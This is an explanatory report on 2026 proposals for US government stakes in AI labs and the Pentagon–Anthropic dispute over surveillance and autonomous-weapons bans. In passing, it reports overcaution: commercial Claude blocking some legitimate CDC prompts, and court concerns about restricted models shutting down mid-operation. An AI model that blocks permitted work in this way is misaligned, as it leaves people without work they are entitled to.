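# How State Equity Stakes and Golden Shares Would Affect AI Labs' Ability to Refuse Harmful Uses

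## What does an AI lab need in order to refuse a use, and what could a state own?

State ownership of AI companies means that a government holds shares, board seats or special voting rights in firms that build AI models. In 2026, American politicians and OpenAI itself proposed that the US government own part of the country's leading AI companies. The proposals concern frontier labs, the few companies that develop the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These labs also sell to defense ministries and intelligence agencies, and they forbid some uses of their products. A government that owned part of a lab would be its customer, regulator and shareholder at the same time. It might use its shares to remove limits it dislikes as a customer, or public ownership might protect a lab somewhat from any one ministry. The effect depends largely on what a lab needs in order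 to refuse a use, and on what exactly the state owns.

### What labs sell to governments, and what they hold back

A detailed public account of such a business comes from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in the lawsuit that Anthropic brought after the Pentagon punished it for refusing two military uses of its models. American defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's model, since 2024. Since March 2025 national security users have had their own version, Claude Gov, which they reach through Anthropic's partner companies, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, listed intelligence analysis, simulation,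 operational planning and cyber operations among the uses. (Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense.)

A use restriction is a contract term or policy by which a lab forbids a use of its model. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* restricts surveillance, tracking, profiling and biometric monitoring in law enforcement. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump’s America* pointed out that OpenAI's policy restricted "unauthorized monitoring of individuals", which may leave room for monitoring that the law authorizes. Government customers can also get looser terms than the public. Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Since January 2026 the Pentagon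 has wanted an "any lawful use" clause in its AI contracts, which would let it use a model for anything the law permits.

A safety commitment is a lab's published promise about how it will test, secure, release or withhold its models, such as a promise not to release a model until certain tests are complete. It binds the lab, not the customer. A government may ask a lab to allow a use it forbids, or to deliver early a model it has promised to hold back.

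### Five things a refusal rests on

A lab's capacity to refuse is its practical ability to decline a use of its models and survive the consequences. It requires five things: a person or body inside the company with the authority to say no, technical control over how the customer runs the model, legal protection against punishment, enough money to do without the customer, and rules that the next management cannot easily undo.

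To refuse a use, a lab needs someone with the authority to decide. Anthropic's public policy, as reproduced in ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy*, lets the company write different terms for some government customers if, "in Anthropic's judgment", the remaining limits and safeguards are adequate. In Delaware, where most large US companies incorporate, the board manages the company or directs those who do, under the Delaware Code's *Board of directors*. Normally the chief executive decides, the board can overrule the chief executive, and the shareholders choose the board, though at some labs a private trust or foundation has a say in who sits on it. A state that buys voting shares gains a say in choosing the board.

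Two American labs have made opposite arrangements for technical control. Anthropic hands its model to the Pentagon and after that cannot see the prompts, alter the model or shut it down, so the district court described its usage policy for defense work as "a purely contractual limit". If the Pentagon broke the terms, Anthropic would have to learn of it from someone else. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes an arrangement in which the model stays in the cloud, OpenAI runs the safety software around it, including classifiers (automated filters that look for forbidden uses), and OpenAI staff with security clearances stay involved. That should let the company notice a breach and act on it. However, the description is OpenAI's own, and the design works only as far as its staff and filters can recognize a forbidden use inside a classified system.

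Technical limits can also block uses that nobody meant to block. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, found that the ordinary commercial version of Claude was blocking some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

Legal protection does not give a lab a right to the customer's business. The district court accepted that the Pentagon may choose any AI vendor it likes, but held that it had gone further and punished Anthropic for its public criticism, violating the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech. Even this limited protection is unsettled. In September 2026 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic under a different statute, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic has asked the full court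 to rehear the case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought in late November that it probably would.

Refusing a use can cost a lab far more than the contract itself. Anthropic's Pentagon agreement was worth at most $200 million, but the company told the district court that the full set of penalties could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", because the Pentagon had told its other contractors to stop dealing with Anthropic. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company in alarm, and investors raised similar worries. Labs do sometimes give up revenue to refuse a use. Amodei wrote that Anthropic gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue to cut off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. But a lab that needs new capital every year is in a weaker position to refuse than one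 that lives on its profits. A state shareholder could make that position better or worse, since it might supply the capital itself.

Finally, a refusal has to outlast the people who made it. Management can quickly rewrite a usage policy. A rule in the company's charter lasts longer, because the directors need a shareholder vote to change it. Contracts can also guard against changes on the government's side. OpenAI says its agreement holds the Pentagon to the surveillance and weapons laws as they stood at signing, even if those laws are later loosened. The clauses OpenAI published support this better for weapons than for surveillance. They cite the weapons directive by its date, January 2023, but for surveillance they refer to several named statutes and to "applicable" directives, with no date fixing which version counts.

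### What a state could own

An equity stake is ownership of shares in a company, with or without votes. The holder of a passive stake has no board seat and gives up or limits its votes, so it receives dividends and gains from any rise in the shares' value but has little or no formal say. A state board seat is a board position filled by a government appointee, whether or not the state holds a stake.

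A golden share is a share, often a single one, that gives its holder special powers such as a veto over listed decisions. *Golden Shares and New State Capitalism*, a briefing from the European Corporate Governance Institute, traces its rise to the privatizations of the 1980s and 1990s, above all in Britain under Margaret Thatcher. Governments sold utilities, telephone companies and arms makers to private investors but kept one share that let them veto a merger, appoint directors, or stop a change in the company's structure. Hult (2025) writes in *With his 'golden share' in U.S. Steel, Trump turns to a mechanism* that such a share falls short of total control but lets its holder outweigh all other shareholders in certain circumstances.

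A government can hold a golden share while owning almost no stock, or own a lot of stock without a golden share, so researchers count the two separately. *Government Control of Privatized Firms* (Bortolotti and Faccio, 2008) does this for 141 privatized companies in developed economies.

For all of these instruments, the distinction that matters most for refusals is between blocking power, which lets the holder stop a company from doing something, and directing power, which lets the holder make it do something. Competition lawyers draw the same line. Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026) explains that a shareholder has "positive" control if it can take a company's strategic decisions alone, and "negative" control if it can only veto them. US small-business rules in the Code of Federal Regulations likewise treat control as "affirmative or negative".

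A state that can only block decisions cannot lift a lab's existing ban on a use, but it could stop the lab from adopting a new ban if new restrictions need its consent. Bargaining can still turn blocking power into something close to directing power, because a state that can veto a share sale the lab badly needs can ask for something in return.

### A company with 1,000 votes

Suppose a company has 1,000 shares, with one vote each, and a board of seven. If every shareholder votes and every director attends, the default rules in the Delaware Code's *Meetings of stockholders* and its provisions on boards give these results.

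| The state holds | Can it pass a decision alone? | Can it block one alone? |
|---|---|---|
| 50 votes (5%) | No | No |
| 500 votes (50%) | No | Yes |
| One of seven directors | No | No |
| One share with a veto over listed matters | No | Yes, but only on the list |

A shareholder resolution needs a majority of the shares present, which is 501 votes if all 1,000 shares are represented. With 50 votes, the state cannot pass a resolution alone, and the other shareholders can pass one without it. But a proposal that the state supports needs only 451 of the other 950 votes, about 47%, while one that it opposes needs 501, about 53%. The state's 50 votes count for more when attendance is low, because a meeting is valid with 501 shares present, and 251 votes then carry a resolution.

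With exactly half of the votes, the state could block a shareholder decision but not pass one alone. A majority is 501 of the 1,000 votes, so neither the state nor the other shareholders could reach it without a vote from the other side. The state could even prevent a valid meeting by staying away, because the others hold only 500 shares and a meeting requires 501.

But a single absent share can break this balance, because the state's 500 shares are then a majority of the 999 present. A shareholder who attends and abstains does not have this effect, since the rule counts shares present and an abstention therefore works like a vote against. Directors win by plurality, meaning that the candidates with the most votes take the seats. If all 500 other votes go to one rival slate, the result is a tie and the sitting directors stay on. If one of those votes is missing, the state can fill every seat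 up for election. Even without a missing vote, US small-business rules treat anyone who owns 50% or more of a company's voting stock as having the power to control it, as the government-contracts lawyers Specht, Tucker and colleagues (2018) note.

Even an owner with a clear majority faces limits. Removing a director mid-term takes a majority of all shares entitled to vote, which is 501 of the 1,000 however few shareholders attend. A charter can also divide the board into three groups with staggered terms, in which case shareholders can by default remove a director only for cause. With groups of two, two and three, an owner of 501 votes would normally need two annual elections to fill four of the seven seats.

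The other directors can easily outvote a single state director. Four directors make a quorum and a majority of those present decides, so a decision needs four votes at a full meeting and three at the smallest. A lone director can block only a decision made in writing without a meeting, which requires everyone's consent, and the others can get round that by holding a meeting. The seat does let the state take part in discussions and see what management plans. If the charter lets the state's own class of shares elect the director, only the state can remove that person without cause, so the appointee has reason to keep the state content. A charter may also give one director several votes, in which case the number of seats doesn't match the number of votes.

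The state could own one of the 1,000 shares, with a veto over selling the company, moving its headquarters abroad and changing its charter. The other 999 votes could not override that veto, but the state would have only a thousandth of the vote on everything else. Unless the veto also covers the usage policy, it gives the state no formal power over what the lab refuses to do.

The size of a stake is therefore a poor guide to power. The US rules on foreign investment, also in the Code of Federal Regulations, give two examples. An investor that buys 13% of a company and the right to appoint one of seven directors, with only standard minority protections, does not control it. An investor with 9% does control the company if it can veto important matters, including the dismissal of senior executives.

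### The test case

Suppose a defense ministry asks a lab to drop its ban on mass domestic surveillance. Amodei's statement gives an example of what such a ban covers. The US government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI could automatically assemble them into a picture of any person's life, for a whole population. Amodei argues that where this is legal, it is only because the law has not caught up with AI. OpenAI, by contrast, concluded from its own negotiations that the Pentagon considers mass domestic surveillance illegal and had no plans for it. If Amodei is right about the law, an "any lawful use" clause would permit much of what the ban forbids, and the lab's refusal may be the only thing preventing it.

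Who decides? In the 1,000-vote company it is the chief executive, subject to the board.

On a board of seven, four directors can overrule a refusal. Shareholders cannot ordinarily order the company to sign a contract, but they can replace directors who refuse to. A state with 5% of the votes, or with one director, cannot replace them alone. A state with 50% probably can at the next election, unless every other shareholder turns up and votes the other way. The holder of a golden share can replace directors only if the share carries a right to appoint them, though a veto over something else the company needs may persuade the board to reconsider.

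How well a lab's refusal is protected depends on whether the ministry already has the model on its own systems, whether a court would stop a reprisal, how long the lab could do without money from the ministry and its contractors, and how easily the next chief executive could delete the ban.

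## What state ownership of AI labs has been proposed?

Between April and July 2026, OpenAI, President Donald Trump and Senator Bernie Sanders each proposed a way for the American public to own part of the country's AI companies. Sanders's plan is a 38-page bill, while Trump described his in a few remarks to reporters. OpenAI published an outline of a fund, then privately discussed a specific stake with the government.

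In *Scaling Sovereign Wealth*, an article on the legal site Lawfare, Wu (2026) distinguishes between two possible aims of such plans, spreading AI's economic gains and strengthening public oversight. A passive stake is enough to spread the gains, but strengthening oversight requires votes, a board seat or a veto.

### OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund

OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (April 2026) proposes a Public Wealth Fund, one of several ideas that the company calls "intentionally early and exploratory". According to the passage quoted in Gardels's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, the fund would hold long-term assets in AI companies and other firms that use AI, and could pay its returns directly to citizens. OpenAI left it to policymakers and AI companies to work out where the fund's first assets would come from. The passage doesn't specify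 how much of any lab the fund would own, who would run it, or whether its shares would carry votes.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has made a more specific proposal elsewhere. According to Gardels, he suggested an annual tax of 2.5% of market value on companies above a certain size, payable in shares that go to the fund. If a company paid in newly issued shares and issued no others, and the fund kept them all, the fund would own about 5% of the company after two years, 22% after ten and half after about 28. Ordinary shares carry votes unless someone removes them, so a plan for sharing wealth could gradually give the fund control of the company.

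Anthropic has also suggested a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund. The findings at the start of Sanders's bill quote Anthropic's proposal for a fund that would "shape the sector's behavior" as well as spread the wealth. Shaping the sector's behavior is closer to oversight than anything in OpenAI's passage.

### Trump's remarks and the 5% stake

On June 5, Trump told reporters on Air Force One that the idea of the government taking stakes in AI companies "almost becomes a partnership with the American public" (Cappelletti and Kim, *Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman are all talking*, Associated Press, 2026). He expected AI executives to visit the White House "probably next week". He named OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI (Tech Times, *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI*, 2026). The announcement surprised Anthropic and some White House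 officials, according to Financial Times reporting that the blog Awesome Capital (2026) reposted.

Stan (2026), in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*, pointed out a day later that no legal mechanism for the idea existed. The administration's earlier deals are a poor guide to the terms it would want because they vary so much. It took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel but a single golden share in U.S. Steel.

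White House officials had been discussing the plan with OpenAI's Altman for over a year, and OpenAI would donate the shares, according to CNBC reporting that SiliconANGLE (2026) summarized. In early July the Financial Times reported the size of the stake, which Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company* gives as 5% of OpenAI, worth about $42.6 billion at the $852 billion valuation of its March funding round. Altman wanted every leading American developer to contribute the same share to a fund modeled on the Alaska Permanent Fund, which pays Alaskans a yearly dividend from the state's oil wealth. The government would pay no cash, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn* (2026), so the stake would not give OpenAI money that would make it easier to refuse a customer.

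The public would not get much at first either. If the vehicle paid out 5% of its value annually, OpenAI's contribution would provide about $6 a year per American. The payment would grow if other labs joined, but the Financial Times, as quoted by Weiß, was unsure that they would. The reports named Anthropic, Google and Meta as possible contributors. Universal Asset Owners' *The State Buys In*, an analysis for investors, found no indication that any of them had agreed, and cited a CNBC report that the administration and Anthropic had not discussed a stake. Microsoft and Meta had reportedly shown little interest, according to eWeek's *Washington Wants a Piece of the AI Boom*.

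If OpenAI were the only lab to give the government shares, a rival that refused a military contract could lose it to a company the government partly owned. David Sherman of io.net, a cloud computing company, raised a more general version of this worry in Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026), saying the stake would amount to a government stamp of approval for one company.

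Axios called the conversations very preliminary and thought a deal with the labs would likely need an act of Congress, since the Intel stake relied on the CHIPS Act, a law that subsidizes chipmaking. Its report doesn't mention votes, board seats or vetoes. Even if the shares carried votes, a 5% stake would be too small to pass or block a decision alone.

Axios raised a different concern: the White House was still deciding when OpenAI could release its most powerful models widely, and owning shares would give the government a financial interest in that decision. Axios, as quoted by Weiß, wrote that OpenAI sought "to clear political obstacles by securing financial buy-in". The stake would make the government a little less willing to hold a model back. The lab's own promises to withhold a model would not change, but the government check behind them would be weaker. The money from a 5% stake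 is small by federal standards, so this effect is probably modest unless voters come to count on the dividend.

### Sanders's 50% tax

The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (S. 4825) is the only one of these plans with legal text. Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced it in the U.S. Senate on June 18, 2026. It would impose a one-time tax, payable only in stock, on every company with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI. Those receipts include revenue from AI data centers, the chips and computers that go into them, advanced robotics, and models trained with at least 10^25 arithmetic operations, a threshold that frontier labs' models meet.

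A company would pay by issuing new shares until the Treasury held half of the total. A company with 1,000 shares would give the Treasury another 1,000 for nothing, so its existing owners would keep their shares but own half as much of the company. This requirement would override the company's charter.

The tax also applies to each class of stock separately. Founders often keep control through shares with extra votes. Suppose a company has 900 ordinary shares with one vote each and 100 founder shares with ten votes each, for a total of 1,900 votes. If the government took its half entirely in new ordinary shares, it would get 1,000 of 2,900 votes, or about 34%. Under the U.S. Senate text, it would receive 900 ordinary shares and 100 founder shares, which would give it half the votes. If a lab had a special class of shares that elects directors, perhaps held by a trust meant to guard its mission,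 the government would receive half of that class too.

Several provisions would keep the government's stake from shrinking, and some could increase it. Whenever the company issued shares to investors or staff, it would have to issue the same number to the government. Private owners would bear all of the dilution when a lab raised money, making capital more expensive for labs that depend on outside funding. If the company bought back shares from its private owners, the government would own more than half. A company that underpaid the tax would face a penalty based on a 60% stake, and if it paid that penalty in stock, the government would hold a clear majority.

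Companies with other lines of business would have 90 days to separate them from their AI business. Google, for instance, would presumably have to split DeepMind from search and advertising. The new AI company could not share directors with a firm outside the AI industry or enter a joint venture with one.

#### Who would cast the votes

The shares would go into a trust fund at the Treasury, and an Independent Commission for Democratic AI would manage them. The president would appoint its seven members with the Senate's consent, choosing four from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader and three from lists drawn up by the Speaker of the House. One member must have experience in privacy and another must represent public safety or national security, so the commission would include both sides of a dispute over surveillance. Members would serve five years, and the president could remove them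 only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. No more than four could belong to one party, which would still allow one party to hold a majority.

The commission would cast all of the fund's votes to elect as many of its own people as possible to each company's board. These directors would have five goals: worker welfare, public safety, fair competition among AI companies, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. Directors normally owe loyalty to the company and its shareholders, but the bill would let the commission's directors pursue the five goals even at the shareholders' expense and shield them from lawsuits for doing so.

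According to the summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, the commission would use its power to stop companies from harming the public and to promote choices that benefit it. It would therefore have the power to direct as well as to block. The bill itself has no clause on weapons, surveillance or any other use of AI. Privacy appears only in the qualifications for one seat, not among the five goals.

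One clause bars the commission from voting its shares in competing companies in a way that coordinates how they compete, which could make it harder to set a common rule on uses. If the commission wanted every lab to refuse mass surveillance work, for example, a company might object that a joint refusal to sell is such coordination. The text doesn't settle whether it is.

Roll Call (2026) noted that the bill is unlikely to pass while Republicans control Congress. According to Cappelletti and Kim, Altman met Sanders in early June, at Altman's request, and told him that he supported public equity in AI companies but not at 50%.

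### The arguments for and against

Sanders argues that the public has a claim on the wealth AI models produce because the models learned from humanity's books, code, art and conversations. The bill's summary estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion at current valuations, enough for a first payment of more than $1,000 to everyone in America. Sanders also wants public control as an end in itself. The public "must have the ability to slow it down", he said in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from his Senate office. Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, defend government stakes more broadly and argue that critics overlook their "civic dividends".

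The American Action Forum, a conservative think tank, makes the main economic case against these proposals. Its analysts argue that a government that owns shares in the leading firms has a reason to protect them from newcomers, and they expect this to reduce innovation. They note that Washington has taken stakes in dozens of companies, but never in an industry's most dominant firms. The objection applies more strongly to the 5% plan, whose fund would profit if the leading firms stayed ahead, than to the Sanders bill, which would impose the same tax on newcomers once they grew large enough. But the bill would give newcomers a strong reason to stay small or sell, because a company with $199 million in AI receipts would owe nothing and one with $201 million would owe a 50% stake.

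Other critics, in Columbia Gorge News, called Sanders's idea "nutty" or predicted that it would drive companies abroad. But under the bill, a lab that moved its legal home overseas would still count as American if its old shareholders kept more than half of the stock, or if it kept its management and a quarter of its staff, pay, assets or income in the United States. These rules would cover most existing labs, but not a new lab founded abroad.

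Investors told Axios that OpenAI's offer of a stake to the government looked like a publicity stunt or a bid for favor with the administration. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may want protection from regulation, Chinese competition and their own struggle to make a profit. A speaker on the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* thought the clearest rationale was to have the government as a chief salesperson. If these critics are right, OpenAI would be trading shares for goodwill. It would then have more to lose by offending the government, which would make it less able to refuse harmful uses, whatever rights the shares carried.

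Some people Axios canvassed preferred to tax the companies' profits or the tokens (units of text) that their models process. For those who want only the money, a tax is simpler because it can pay for the same dividends without making the government a shareholder. Equity lets the public share in growth that the companies have not yet booked as profit, but the income is less certain. At the end of July, Fortune (2026) asked how the government would earn anything from such stakes. Under Sanders's bill, Congress could spend 5% of the fund's value each year, but no payment could require the fund to sell shares. The cash would have to come from the labs' dividends or from elsewhere in the budget. If it came from dividends, the commission would have a reason to want more revenue from every customer, including the Pentagon.

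Supporters of a fund usually answer the worry about political control by pointing to well-run funds abroad. A Hoover Institution article explains that in Canada, a board rather than elected officials appoints the fund's management and sets its investment policy, and changing the governing law requires broad agreement among the provinces and the federal government. Sanders's commission would have weaker protection, since it would be part of the Treasury and an ordinary act of Congress could change it. The article also describes Norway's roughly $2 trillion fund. Norwegian politicians still argue over which companies the fund should exclude on ethical grounds and how it should use its votes, even though it holds small stakes around the world. A commission that owned half of every American lab would face the same arguments about each disputed contract.

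By November, the wider debate had turned to government control. In *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State*, Klaassen (2026) counted 40 companies in which the US government owned stakes and called the stakes "bids for control" that, unlike past rescues, had no exit strategy.

### Which plans would reach a decision about use?

Only the Sanders bill would clearly give the state a say in what a lab refuses.

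| Plan | Stake | Votes and board seats | Formal power over uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund | Not specified | Not specified | None as written |
| Altman's yearly 2.5% | About 5% after two years, 22% after ten | Not specified | Grows with the stake, if the shares vote |
| OpenAI's 5% offer | 5% | Not reported | Little, even if the shares vote |
| Trump's partnership | Not specified | Not specified | Unknown |
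| Sanders bill | 50% of every class | All votes, and as many directors as they can elect | Probably decisive |

If the bill became law, the commission would hold exactly half of a lab's votes. Because some of the other shareholders usually don't vote, it could expect to fill every board seat that came up for election. If the Pentagon asked the lab to drop its ban on mass domestic surveillance, the commission's directors could keep the ban or remove it.

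The five goals would not determine whether the directors should keep the ban or drop it. A director could argue that public safety requires keeping it despite the lost revenue, or that it requires dropping it because surveillance catches terrorists. Either way, the director would have legal protection that no ordinary director has. The outcome would depend on who sat on the commission, and four members of one party would be enough to decide it. The public might not learn of the decision. The commission would have to publish its shareholder votes every quarter, but a board's decision on a contract is not a shareholder vote, and the yearly report on the directors' actions would omit anything the law forbids disclosing, such as classified work.

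## How can a government press a lab that it does not own?

The US government owned no part of Anthropic when the Pentagon tried to remove the company's limits on its models in early 2026. But it had bargaining power as a large customer, and it could use procurement and national security laws against a supplier. State ownership would add to those powers, so its effect on refusals depends partly on how much pressure a government can already apply. Anthropic's case is unusually well documented because two federal courts examined it, reaching opposite results within a month.

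### How a contract negotiation became an ultimatum

Until late 2025 the Pentagon accepted Anthropic's terms. It cleared the company for Top Secret work after 18 months of vetting, and when it awarded the July 2025 agreement, the terms already banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the department had not regarded the bans as a security risk.

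In fall 2025 the two sides began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and let the department, its contractors and its subcontractors use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two bans. From December to March, Amodei exchanged emails and draft clauses with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei defended the bans partly on technical grounds, arguing that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably and that in domestic surveillance it might collect more about Americans than its user intended. He also offered repeatedly to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

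On January 9, 2026, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. After that, any concession to Anthropic would have been an exception to department policy.

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, gave the court an account of the meeting that the government did not dispute. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. He added that other vendors had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over the department. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he said, he would cut the company off from the department, its partners and other agencies, and issue a supply chain risk designation, a formal finding that excludes a supplier's product from defense systems.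 He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on February 26.

### What followed the refusal

President Trump posted his response at 3:47 p.m. on February 27, a little over an hour before the deadline. He told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out, and threatened civil and criminal consequences if the company was unhelpful in the meantime. About an hour later, Hegseth directed his department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and announced that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do business with the company. This reached far beyond the Pentagon's own purchases, since a firm that sold boots to the Army and used Claude for its accounts would have had to give up one or the other.

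The formal justification came afterwards. Michael wrote a four-page memorandum dated March 2, Hegseth signed the designation on March 3, and Anthropic received notice on March 4. That morning Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to an agreement. Days later, the department's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed from Pentagon systems within 180 days.

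The Treasury, the State Department, the Department of Veterans Affairs and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had no part in the dispute, but they also cut off Claude or moved to do so in about a week. One partner with an Anthropic contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a rival model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

The government still wanted Anthropic's best technology. In April the company announced Mythos, a new model deployed at first for defensive cybersecurity. White House officials discussed working with the company on it, and according to news reports in the court record, the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use it. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, took this as evidence that officials did not really fear sabotage. It also suggests that a lab with a model the government badly wants keeps some bargaining power, even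 while officially labeled a danger.

### Two lawsuits under two statutes

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws that send disputes to different courts, so the company filed two cases on March 9. According to its brief in the Washington appeals court (Anthropic, 2026), that case concerned only one of the designations. The California case covered the other, along with Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

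| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | Section 3252 of Title 10, on Pentagon procurement | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage or subvert a system | Manipulate a product so as to deny its function |
| Request for quick relief | Granted March 26 | Refused April 8 |
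| Ruling | For Anthropic, August 27 | For the Pentagon, 2–1, September 25 |

#### The California ruling

Lin first asked whether the government had punished Anthropic for protected speech. Anthropic had to prove that its speech was a substantial motive for the government's actions. The government then had to prove that it would have acted the same way regardless. Much of the evidence came from Hegseth's post, in which he accused the company of "arrogance" and ideological posturing. Michael's memorandum also supported Anthropic's claim, since he attributed the growing risk partly to the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

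The government answered that it had acted only after Anthropic refused the contract term, so the refusal must have been the reason. Lin rejected this for several reasons. Anthropic's restrictions had been in place for two years without trouble. Government lawyers had also argued that Anthropic might secretly alter its models whatever the contract said, so signing would not have removed the supposed risk.

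Lin also ruled against the government on the statute. She read section 3252 as aimed at covert acts such as planting malicious code, and held that it does not cover a supplier that openly insists on a contract term. The law also requires the secretary to consider less intrusive measures, and she found no sign that Hegseth had. By then the government had conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for barring contractors from all business with Anthropic, and that Anthropic cannot access a model once the Pentagon is running it. Axios expected the government to appeal (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

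#### The Washington ruling

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, had signaled its view in April, when it refused to suspend the designation while the case went on. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference in how the military obtains AI during a war. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Judge Neomi Rao called the technology a "fundamental black box" at the May hearing.

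Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion in September, and Rao joined it. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains the reasoning in detail. The 2018 law covers the risk that any person may "manipulate" a product to deny its function, and the majority held that it does not require a bad motive. Anthropic pointed out that it cannot turn Claude off remotely. The majority replied that Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior when it trains each new version, and that the Pentagon cannot keep using an old version forever.

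On free speech, the majority accepted that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy of AI safety, but held that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term. In its April order, the court had already described the refusal as the impetus for the designation (reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*, 2026).

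The 2018 law normally gives a company 30 days' notice and a chance to respond, according to a Lawfare analysis. Hegseth skipped this step, citing urgency. The majority held that any error was harmless, because Anthropic received the Pentagon's materials on March 19, responded to them, and lost its request for reconsideration on June 3. In practice, the government could exclude the company before hearing its objections.

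Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought "manipulate", listed beside words like "sabotage", must mean deliberate and deceptive acts. She also warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

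Anthropic petitioned the full court for a rehearing on October 13, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). By November 20, the full court had not decided whether to take the case. Morse expects it to, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

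#### What the rulings leave a lab that refuses

The two courts disagree less than their results suggest. The D.C. Circuit majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower statute, and neither court recognized a right to refuse a use and keep the government as a customer. Lin protected Anthropic from punishment for publicly arguing about its refusal, and from penalties that affected its unrelated business.

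The majority's reading creates a problem for any lab that sells to the Pentagon. All the frontier labs train their models to decline some requests, and on this reading their reasons don't matter. OpenAI might even be more exposed than Anthropic, because it runs its own filters and could block a request during an operation, which Anthropic cannot do. Better technical control would make a lab's refusals more effective but also give the Pentagon stronger grounds to exclude the lab.

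### The government's case

The Pentagon's position rests on a serious argument about democracy. Voters choose the president, Congress writes the laws that limit the military, and courts enforce them. If a private company can forbid something that the president, Congress and the courts all permit, its chief executive has a say over national defense that nobody granted. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, a Trump-aligned think tank, Thayer (2026) accepted that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but objected to a critical supplier controlling lawful military uses while it stays in the supply chain.

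The majority also had a practical concern. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes its worry about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail. Michael told the court that Anthropic's leaders had said in December that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its bans. No commander could plan around that requirement. He also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Media reports in the record connect this to the software company Palantir and the January 3 raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. However, Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic had no objection to that use, and Lin found no sign that the company had tried to stop it.

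These arguments give the Pentagon good reason not to buy a model with restrictions it dislikes. Amodei never disputed that, and he wrote that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions. But the arguments do not explain why a company whose work has no military role should have to stop using Claude.

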